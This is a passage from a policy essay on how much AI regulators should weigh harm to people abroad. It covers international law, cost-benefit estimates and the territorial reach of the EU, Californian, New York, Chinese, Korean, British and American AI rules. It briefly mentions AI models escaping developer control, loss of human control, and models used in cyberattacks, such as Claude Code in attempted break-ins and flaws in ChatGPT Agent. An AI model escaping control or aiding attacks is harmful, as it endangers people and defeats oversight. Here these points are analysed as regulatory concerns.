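Tran draws on environmental law, nuclear liability and vaccine injury schemes for ways to compensate victims of cross-border AI accidents. The options include strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, and a common compensation fund. Such schemes would cover people whom due diligence leaves out. If a state and its developers take every reasonable precaution and a model still causes deaths abroad, nobody has broken the no-harm rule, so the victims' families have no claim under it.

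### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They start by observing that experts disagree about how likely extinction is but generally accept that the probability is above zero. They then invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them.

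The professors treat precaution as a general principle of international law. In its climate opinion, the ICJ listed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply other rules, but did not treat it as a separate obligation. The Court did agree with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that precaution is part of due diligence, so a state falls short if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If the no-harm rule covers AI, the professors may therefore not need their stronger claim. Even then, the best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, refers to "cost-effective measures", so states could still dispute whether they must take expensive ones.

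Relying on the right to life raises the question of whether a state owes that right to people abroad. The answer matters a great deal for a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people in another country, but hardly at all for human extinction, because protecting a state's own residents from extinction would protect everyone else too.

The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice has long held that this can include people abroad, for example in occupied territory, but in 2025 it declined to say exactly when. The UN committee that monitors the treaty went further in 2018, saying that a state must consider people elsewhere whose right to life the state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has long resisted applying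 the treaty outside its territory, and China has signed but never ratified it.

Regional courts disagree about whether people harmed abroad come under a state's jurisdiction. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised Colombia, which was worried about large construction projects in the Caribbean, that they can if the state controls the activity that harms them and that activity causes the violation of their rights. A regulator's control over a developer could meet this test, but neither the United States nor Canada has joined the treaty that the court interprets.

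The European Court of Human Rights refused to take that step in *Duarte Agostinho* in April 2024. Six young people in Portugal had brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The court held that a state's control over emissions that affect people abroad does not give it jurisdiction over those people. It feared that a wider test would let people almost anywhere bring claims against European states. It dismissed the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. On the same day, it ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women who had challenged Switzerland's climate policy.

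The European court's concern about unlimited claims also applies to AI, since a popular model can affect people in every country. But the causal link may be easier to trace than in *Duarte Agostinho*. Dozens of states contributed to the warming in that case, whereas a single regulator might have had the power to stop a particular model's release.

It remains unclear whether a speculative risk is enough to trigger the duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden themselves count extinction from AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the scenarios behind a Californian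 safety bill as "speculative fiction". Other critics point out that precaution can also be a reason not to regulate, if delaying AI would lead to deaths too.

The strength of the evidence should affect what the law requires. Expert concern about extinction seems enough reason for a capable state to investigate and require inexpensive safeguards, but a weaker basis for claiming that international law already requires a ban. The case for a legal duty is stronger for documented dangers, such as the use of Claude Code in attempted break-ins around the world in 2025.

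### What the duty leaves undecided

The no-harm rule binds states, so a person harmed abroad usually depends on their own government to complain. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction.

The rule rarely binds an AI agency directly. International law treats an agency's failures as those of its state, but the agency's powers come from domestic law. American courts try to read ambiguous statutes consistently with international law, but a clear statute prevails. If Congress told an agency to consider only residents, the agency would have to obey, even if this put the United States in breach. Germany's constitution ranks the general rules of international law above ordinary statutes, so the duty could bind a German regulator more strongly.

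The no-harm rule also doesn't supply a value for w, the weight given to harm abroad. In the earlier example of a $400 million security rule that would mostly save lives abroad, the state would have to decide whether the danger abroad is serious and whether the precaution is reasonable. The cost is about 0.14% of private investment in American AI in 2025, so the precaution looks affordable. The answer would be less obvious at $4 billion or $40 billion, and the cases don't establish how much a state must spend before it may stop. They also allow a regulator to disregard minor injuries to millions of foreign users, even if those injuries add up to more harm than a single disaster.

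## When counting foreigners changes the decision

The dispute over w, the weight given to harm abroad, matters to a regulator only if different weights lead to different decisions. For the worst AI risks, they may not. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would kill most of the regulator's own public, so an agency that counted only residents would already have enough reason to prevent it.

### A package that pays for itself at home

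The best support for this claim is a calculation by Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out what that is worth to Americans:

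1. The world's population will stay below 9 billion, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. If everyone faces the same risk, the package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
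4. Discounting at 7% a year, as though the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

Without counting any foreigners, the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Even if the government ignored Americans not yet born, the benefit would be worth about $517 billion.

Shulman and Thornley chose a low value of life and a high discount rate, both of which count against the package. The 0.1-point cut in risk is much harder to check. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the evidence about this one, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but no historical record can confirm either number.

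The starting level of risk is also a judgement, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over time, these give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. That figure limits how large a cut is believable, though it doesn't enter the calculation directly. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is modest if the risk is 1.85%, but impossible if the risk is only 0.05%.

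The table shows how the benefit changes with the inputs. The rows for $646 billion and $8 trillion use their figures, and the other rows apply the same method.

| Cut in the decade's risk (percentage points) | Value of preventing a death | Discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $7 million | 7% | $65 billion | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | 0.8 |
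| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8 trillion | 20 |

With the cautious inputs, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. With the department's main value of life and a 3% discount rate, 0.025 points is enough.

Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package goes to preventing pandemics, and very little, at most $10 billion, goes to AI safety and governance. They can defend the pandemic measures without forecasting anything unprecedented, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. There is no comparable record of AI disasters. The package also pays for research and monitoring and doesn't delay any product, so its cost doesn't include what the public would lose if a regulator held back a useful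 model.

### Where residents' lives are not enough

Shulman and Thornley themselves give an example in which counting only Americans would block a worthwhile measure. The measure would lower the decade's risk by the same 0.1 percentage points but cost $1 trillion. On their conservative figures, Americans would gain only $646 billion, so the United States should not pay for it alone, but a coalition of countries should split the cost and go ahead. To cover the remaining $354 billion, the United States would need partners with about 180 million people who valued their safety as highly as Americans do.

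Each government in this coalition can pay less than its own residents gain, so none has to care about foreigners. Diplomats could therefore get the measure adopted even with w at 0. A regulator usually can't, because it has no power to make other governments share the cost when it orders a domestic company to take a precaution. If no coalition forms, the decision depends on w.

A very small weight on foreigners may be enough to change the decision. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion and its annual output at about $117 trillion. If every life is valued at the American figure, the same cut in risk is worth about $16 trillion worldwide, and the $1 trillion measure passes once w exceeds 0.02. If the value of a life is scaled to national income, the worldwide benefit is about $2.4 trillion, and w has to exceed 0.2.

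Smaller countries face this problem much sooner. In a country of 18 million, a cut of 0.1 points would prevent 9,900 expected deaths among residents. Even at the American value of life, that is worth only about $35 billion, less than a tenth of the package's $400 billion cost.

A small country would never buy the whole package of precautions, but it might control one that protects everybody. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and is home to ASML, which supplies the machines that print the most advanced AI chips. Suppose a Dutch rule on those machines cut the global risk by 0.1 points and cost the Dutch $50 billion. A regulator that counted only residents would reject the rule, although it would prevent about 4.5 million expected deaths worldwide. If the regulator placed the same monetary value on Dutch and foreign lives before weighting them, giving foreigners a weight of one-thousandth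 would reverse the decision.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a minister's lecture, describes human survival as a global public good. Every country benefits no matter which one pays, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay, as in the earlier two-country example. Residents of every country have an interest in survival, but in most countries that interest accounts for only a small part of the precaution's value.

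### The range in which the weight matters

The general result follows from the test for adopting a rule, H + (w × F) > C. If the harm prevented at home, H, already exceeds the cost, C, the rule passes at any weight. If C is greater than H and F together, where F is the harm prevented abroad, the rule fails even when foreigners count equally. Giving foreigners a weight of w instead of 0 changes the decision only when

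H < C < H + (w × F)

Within that range, the rule passes if w is greater than (C − H) / F.

For a risk that threatens everyone equally, the width of the range depends on the country's share of the world's population. Americans make up about 4%, so if every life has the same value, the worldwide benefit of a precaution is about 25 times the American benefit. The weight given to foreigners can therefore determine whether a precaution is worth taking if it costs between 1 and 25 times its benefit to Americans. For the country of 18 million, the range runs from 1 to about 455 times the domestic benefit.

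Disagreement about the size of the risk can matter as much as disagreement about whether to count foreigners. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%, while specialists put it at 5%. If the superforecasters are right, removing one-hundredth of the risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States and $216.9 billion to the world, with every life valued at $7 million. The author warns that the calculations have not been checked, and the forecasts predate ChatGPT.

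Suppose an AI rule would achieve that cut and cost $50 billion. If the superforecasters are right, the rule fails when only Americans are counted and passes if w is above 0.2. If the specialists are right, the benefit to Americans rises to about $58 billion, so the rule passes without counting foreigners at all. Two officials who give foreigners the same weight could therefore disagree about the rule because they accept different estimates. If both accept the specialists' estimate, they could agree on the rule even if they give foreigners very different weights.

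Regulators also decide how strict to be, so the weight they give foreigners matters more often than it would if they only decided whether to act. The first week of testing a model may catch the worst faults, and each further week will probably catch fewer. A regulator that counts only residents should stop when another week burdens residents more than it benefits them. One that also counts foreigners should continue for longer if the tests mostly protect people abroad. Both would require the first week, so counting foreigners can change how much testing a regulator requires even when it doesn't change whether the regulator requires any.

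*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) provides a way to estimate the difference. Jones asks what a self-interested United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, if it ignores future generations. His main case assumes that this risk is 1% over a decade, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national output every year.

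Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the recommended spending averaged 8.1%. The country should spend at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, and nothing in 33%, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% at more than $310 billion a year.

To represent a modest concern for future people, Jones also triples the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, which raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Foreigners' lives would enter his formula in the same way. If their lives are valued at the American figure, giving everyone outside the United States a weight of only about 0.08 would triple the total and nearly double the spending. Counting foreigners could also justify spending in some cases where the formula otherwise recommends none, though not where the spending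 doesn't work. For example, if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, a self-interested United States should spend nothing. A roughly threefold rise in the benefit would justify some spending, and weighting foreigners equally would multiply the benefit by about 25.

### Harm that falls mainly abroad

The argument that residents would die too fails when nearly all the victims live abroad. Criminals who use AI to break into computers have good reason to pick weak targets, such as a hospital that runs old software and has no security staff. If most of those hospitals are in poorer countries, criminals could use an American developer's model to do great damage while barely affecting Americans.

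The table below uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, for four precautions that an American regulator might consider separately. The last three columns show the benefit the regulator counts at each weight and whether the precaution passes.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented at home | Harm prevented abroad | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close accounts linked to known attackers | 20 | 40 | 600 | 40, yes | 100, yes | 640, yes |
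| Check the identity of users who ask for hacking tools | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 50, no | 150, yes | 1,050, yes |
| Delay release for six weeks while foreign hospitals fix their software | 600 | 60 | 1,500 | 60, no | 210, no | 1,560, yes |
| Remove the model's security skills altogether | 3,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 80, no | 280, no | 2,080, no |

Everyone would close the attackers' accounts, and nobody would remove the model's security skills, which defenders need too. The identity checks pass once w exceeds 0.05, but the delay passes only once w exceeds 0.36. An official who gives foreigners some weight, but much less than residents, would require the checks but not the delay.

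Even with w at 1, the delay would fail if the $1.5 billion represented deaths counted at the American value and the regulator reduced that value to reflect foreign incomes one-twentieth as high.

### What foreigners gain from AI

Safety rules can also cost foreigners something, because many of them use AI. A delay in California can keep a better model from a clinic in Nairobi as well as from an attacker. If L is what a rule costs people abroad, the full test is

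H + (w × F) > C + (w × L)

When L is greater than F, foreigners lose more from the rule than they gain, so giving them more weight weakens the case for the rule. Suppose the six-week delay would cost foreign users $1.2 billion. With equal weighting, the regulator would compare $1.56 billion in benefits with $1.8 billion in costs and reject the delay it had approved.

Counting effects abroad can also show that a rule that is good for residents does more harm than good overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States requires a year of extra testing for a medical model. The testing prevents $500 million of harm at home and costs residents $300 million. It prevents another $200 million of harm abroad, but it deprives foreign clinics with few doctors of better care worth $900 million.

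| Weight | Benefits counted ($ millions) | Costs counted ($ millions) | Require the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 500 | 300 | Yes |
| w = 0.1 | 520 | 390 | Yes |
| w = 1 | 700 | 1,200 | No |

The regulator might avoid the conflict by letting foreign health authorities approve the model for their own countries while the American tests continue. If releasing the model in one country would make it available in others, the regulator has to choose.

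Kenyan patients may already benefit from AI made elsewhere. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi with more than 100 clinical officers. The tool comments on the officers' notes, and the officers make the decisions. Penda's staff reviewed cases and found some improvements in care after clinicians received the tool's feedback.

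These gains are easy to overlook because they don't appear in developers' accounts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed about $124, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was about $14 billion in 2025. If foreign users also gain far more than they pay, a regulator that looked only at lost sales would badly underestimate L.

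On those figures, losing every chatbot for a month would cost American users about $14 billion. Most safety rules would cost much less, because people could keep using existing models while they waited for the next one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on hypothetical answers. Half of users would have accepted about $11, so a minority who value the tools very highly account for much of the total.

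*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), estimates that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year in 86 countries. The estimate is based on records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, scaled up for its share of the market. Other assumptions about Claude's market share give between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion. Low-income countries receive a disproportionately small share of the gains. In Tanzania, nearly all the gains are in professional jobs, which employ fewer than 5% of workers.

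Fan and Nguyen value time at local wages, so an hour saved in Tanzania counts for much less than an hour saved in Australia. A regulator that used their figures for foreigners' gains but the American value of a life for foreigners' deaths would lean towards strict rules. That may be justified, since American agencies also value rich and poor people's lives equally while counting their different earnings. But the regulator should give the lives AI saves abroad the same value as the lives a safety rule would save.

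The potential gains are far larger if AI transforms medicine. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligent AI might prevent many of those deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would raise this to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of AI killing everyone was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

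Bostrom doesn't conclude that regulators should accept such risks, because waiting can make AI safer. In most cases he models, the best delay is at most a few years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average. A regulator that gave extra priority to the worst off worldwide might therefore tolerate more risk than one that served only Americans.

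Equal weighting doesn't lead to that conclusion by itself. If foreigners bear 96% of the danger and would receive 96% of the medical gains, counting foreigners multiplies both the danger and the gains by 25 and leaves the comparison unchanged. Giving foreigners equal weight affects the comparison only when the dangers and the gains fall on different people. Bostrom leaves aside who would receive the new treatments, although he accepts that citizens of the leading country might benefit more. If a cure reached Kenya ten years after California, Kenyans would face the danger from the first day and wait a decade for the benefit. A regulator that counted them would then have reason to be more cautious than one that counted only Americans.

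## Whose safety current AI laws protect

None of the main AI laws specifies how much a foreigner's life should count. How far they protect foreigners depends on which companies and products they cover and how they define the harm they are meant to prevent. Many cover only products offered at home, but their definitions of harm often don't mention where the victims live. European law may therefore give a person in Kenya some protection against harm from a model that is also sold in Europe, but none against harm from a model that a European company makes only for export.

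### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 1, the Act's two main purposes are to make the EU's internal market work better and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". The phrase "in the Union" could refer to where the systems are or to where the harm occurs. If it refers to the systems, the Act's purpose includes protecting someone in Dakar from a system in Paris.

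Article 2 is more specific. It applies the Act to:

- providers that put an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based
- deployers, meaning organisations that use AI in their work, if they are established or located in the EU
- providers and deployers elsewhere, if people use the system's output in the EU
- affected people who are located in the EU.

The definitions narrow this further for providers. "Placing on the market" means making a product available on the EU market for the first time, and "putting into service" means supplying it for first use in the EU. A French company that sells an AI system only to the Kenyan police does neither, so it has none of a provider's duties.

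Under the EU's AI Act, deployers based in the EU may have duties to people outside it. Suppose a Dutch bank uses AI in Amsterdam to assess loan applicants in Kenya. Article 2 covers the bank because it is established in the EU, even if the people it assesses are elsewhere. A court might limit the Act to effects in Europe, but the more natural reading is that the bank must use the system as carefully as it would for Dutch applicants. The Kenyan applicants would have weaker rights. The Act lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but Article 2 covers affected people only if they are in the EU.

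The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the main change postponed the requirements for many high-risk systems. The current version of the Act's *Article 2* has the same rules on territory as the original.

### When a risk counts as systemic

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society.

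This wording is difficult to apply. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* discusses a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds that the wording allows two interpretations. They differ over where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the internal market. He worries that developers will exploit the ambiguity. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, includes a significant impact on the Union market in its summary of the definition.

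Under the Commission's interpretation, harm abroad matters if enough of it reaches the European economy. This is close to the spillback argument. A pandemic that began in Brazil would easily qualify, but an attack that shut down mobile payments in Kenya might not, even if it left millions of people unable to buy food.

In practice the difference is often small, because safeguards that keep a model from helping someone make a pathogen may protect people outside Europe as well as Europeans. Foreigners are more exposed when safeguards fail only in certain languages. If a model's safeguards work in French but fail in Swahili, most of the victims may live outside Europe.

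Other parts of the EU AI Act are less restrictive. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents and chain reactions that could affect an entire city, without stating where the city must be. (Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties.) The definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of "a person", with no residence requirement. By contrast, the definition of a "widespread infringement" refers to people residing in EU member states. The drafters limited a definition by residence when they wanted to, which supports reading "a person" as anyone.

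The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds detail. It is voluntary, and companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

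The descriptions of these risks have no geographic limit. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the Code lists a significant impact on the Union market as an essential characteristic of those. A developer therefore has to consider whether its model could assist a large cyberattack anywhere in the world, though it has no clear duty to look for an unlisted danger that would affect only people outside Europe.

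The Code's rules on reporting incidents are broader. A signatory has ten days to report a death to which its model contributed, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules don't exclude a death in Nairobi, but the report goes to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities in Europe. The Code doesn't require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. The experts who chaired the drafting urged the AI Office to use what it learns from developers to work more closely with other jurisdictions.

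It is still uncertain how the AI Office will use these powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, access models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. The code's drafting chairs thought the office's AI safety unit needed to grow to 100 staff. The Commission does not appear to have decided publicly whether a disaster confined to another continent could count as systemic.

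### Selling abroad what Europe bans

The sharpest dispute about foreigners during the drafting of the Act concerned exports. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to adopt its amendments to the draft (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). One amendment would have extended the Act to EU-based providers that sold prohibited systems abroad. Parliament reasoned that if a practice was unacceptable in Europe because it harmed fundamental rights, it was unacceptable elsewhere too.

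The proposal covered only prohibited practices, so a company could still have exported a high-risk system for hiring or border control without meeting the Act's requirements. Amnesty International wanted a complete ban on facial recognition for identification, including its development, sale and export.

While the negotiations continued, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* reported that China had used digital surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes aimed at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups, and that Israeli police had used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem. These cases show that European technology has contributed to abuses abroad, but Parliament's amendment might not have stopped the sales. An ordinary camera isn't an AI system, and the final Act restricts live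 facial recognition by police but doesn't ban it completely.

The negotiators left the export ban out of their December 2023 deal. In Amnesty International's *Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, its adviser Mher Hakobyan called the result "a dangerous double standard", because European companies could still profit abroad from social scoring systems that were illegal at home. A coalition that included Amnesty and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, made the same complaint after Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. EDRi's *A dangerous precedent* objected that the Act did not address how AI systems developed by EU companies affect people outside the EU.

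According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act added two prohibited practices, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The amendments didn't change the rules on territory, so the Act doesn't stop a European company from exporting systems for those practices either, although other laws might.

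There are reasonable arguments for leaving exports out. The Act is mainly a law about the EU's internal market, and the EU regulates foreign trade under a different treaty power. A 2021 regulation already requires exporters to get a licence for some surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression. An export ban might also achieve little if Chinese or American companies sold the same systems instead. Some prohibitions also reflect European judgements that other democracies might not share. Kenya's parliament could decide to let employers monitor workers' emotions, for example, and it isn't obvious that the EU should overrule it.

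The argument from treaty powers is the weakest. Since 2005 the EU has banned exports of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture, purely to protect people elsewhere, so it could have passed a similar rule for AI. The 2021 regulation focuses on covert surveillance and would not obviously apply to social scoring. Respect for other countries' choices is a better argument, but only where the people affected had some say in them. Uyghurs did not choose the surveillance that China imposed on them. Even on Nagel's argument, policies may not violate foreigners' basic rights.

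### California and New York

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the state's AI law may matter more to foreigners than most national AI laws. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

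The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to either of two results in a single incident:

- more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury
- property damage exceeds $1 billion.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

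Nothing in the Act limits where the victims live, so on its plain wording, 51 deaths in Kenya would meet its threshold just as 51 deaths in Los Angeles would. In its findings, the legislature mentions Californians when it describes the benefits of AI, but refers more generally to "the public" when it describes the dangers. California's Labor Code section 1107, which protects employees who report such dangers, uses the same threshold and has no residence limit either.

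The $1 billion property threshold protects countries less equally. Malawi's annual output is a little over $10 billion, so an attack could ruin much of its economy without causing enough damage to reach the threshold. The same attack on a rich country would easily pass it.

Many of the harms that foreigners are most likely to suffer fall outside the definition. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge was below the threshold. A diagnostic model that misses cancers in Kenya may cause hundreds of deaths, but they would occur one at a time and involve no crime. If criminals closely direct a model that attacks foreign hospitals, its developer could argue that the criminals provided meaningful oversight.

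The Act also gives officials little power to prevent the harm it describes. Developers must assess catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the results and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But no official can block the release of a model because it is too dangerous to people in California or elsewhere.

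The office and the attorney general may also pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the Act doesn't list foreign governments. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and the Act doesn't say that the authority must be American. A developer could perhaps comply by warning the police in Nairobi, but might also comply by telling only the FBI. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how the office treats harm abroad.

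The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. It imposed a stronger duty than California's law, forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Like California's law, it didn't require the victims to live in the state, or even in the United States, but it applied only to models that were developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

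Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's and, like California's, is not limited to harm to residents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. But the legislature removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Foreigners lost more from that change than they gained from the lower threshold, because the ban would have protected them even if their own governments did nothing.

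Federal law could override both acts. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute overriding either act by early December 2026. California's act expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

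A federal law that replaced the two state laws might change whose harm counts, even if it kept the same threshold. An agency writing significant rules under it would normally apply Circular A-4's default focus on domestic effects, which the state laws don't share.

### China and South Korea

China has no single AI law comparable to the EU's. Its main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can block access to it in China.

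China's measures on generative AI are meant to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. They do not forbid officials from considering harm abroad, but they do not apply to a Chinese company that offers a model only to foreigners. This matters because many Chinese models are open-weight, so people abroad can download them.

Foreigners may still benefit from the measures indirectly. Developers such as DeepSeek offer services in China as well, and any safeguards they build into a model for Chinese users may remain in the copies that foreigners download. However, much of what the authorities check is political content, and those checks do little to protect a hospital in Malawi. A voluntary framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 is more relevant to foreigners because it covers loss of control and the misuse of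 AI to make weapons.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so an American company can have duties under it. The Act doesn't specify whether those duties also apply to a Korean company that develops a model at home and sells it only to foreigners. This omission leaves more room for protecting foreigners than China's express exemption does.

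The Korean Act's statement of purpose refers to the rights and dignity of the Korean people, but its definition of "high-impact" AI refers to risks to human life, physical safety and basic rights, without mentioning nationality. A Korean official could cite the definition to justify considering deaths abroad, or the statement of purpose to justify ignoring them. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies have had little reason to test either reading.

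### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States also have public institutes that test advanced models. These institutes can't order a company to do anything, and developers give them access voluntarily. Each institute's mission therefore affects what it studies and whom it warns, but gives it no control over what developers release.

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is the clearest reference to people abroad in any of these mandates, but it leaves open whether they count as much as people in the UK.

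In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would protect British citizens and those of the country's allies. That description includes Canadians but may not include Kenyans. The institute describes its mission more broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

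The American institute changed more. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose founding members included Kenya. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the main point of contact for American AI companies. Its tasks now include evaluating risks to US national security and assessing foreign AI systems. It also represents American interests abroad and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by other governments. If Kenya proposed strict rules for American models, the center's stated role would be to resist those it considered excessive.

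The institutes' work has protected foreigners more than these missions suggest. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and the fix protected users in every country. The British institute also gives away the software it uses to test models, so governments with few experts can use it too.

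These benefits depend on foreigners using the same product as residents and facing the same danger. Neither institute's current mission gives it a clear reason to test whether a model is safe in a language that few people at home speak, or to warn a country that isn't an ally.

The table compares the texts. "Exports" means systems or models that a company supplies only to customers abroad.

| Law or body | Whose harm counts | Does it cover exports? |
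|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly people in the EU; systemic risks must significantly affect the EU market | No, even if the EU bans the system at home |
| EU Code of Practice | Anyone, for the four listed risks; other risks must significantly affect the EU market | No |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, above 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | Yes, it has no exemption for them |
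| New York's RAISE Act | Anyone, above a similar threshold | Probably, if the model has a link to New York |
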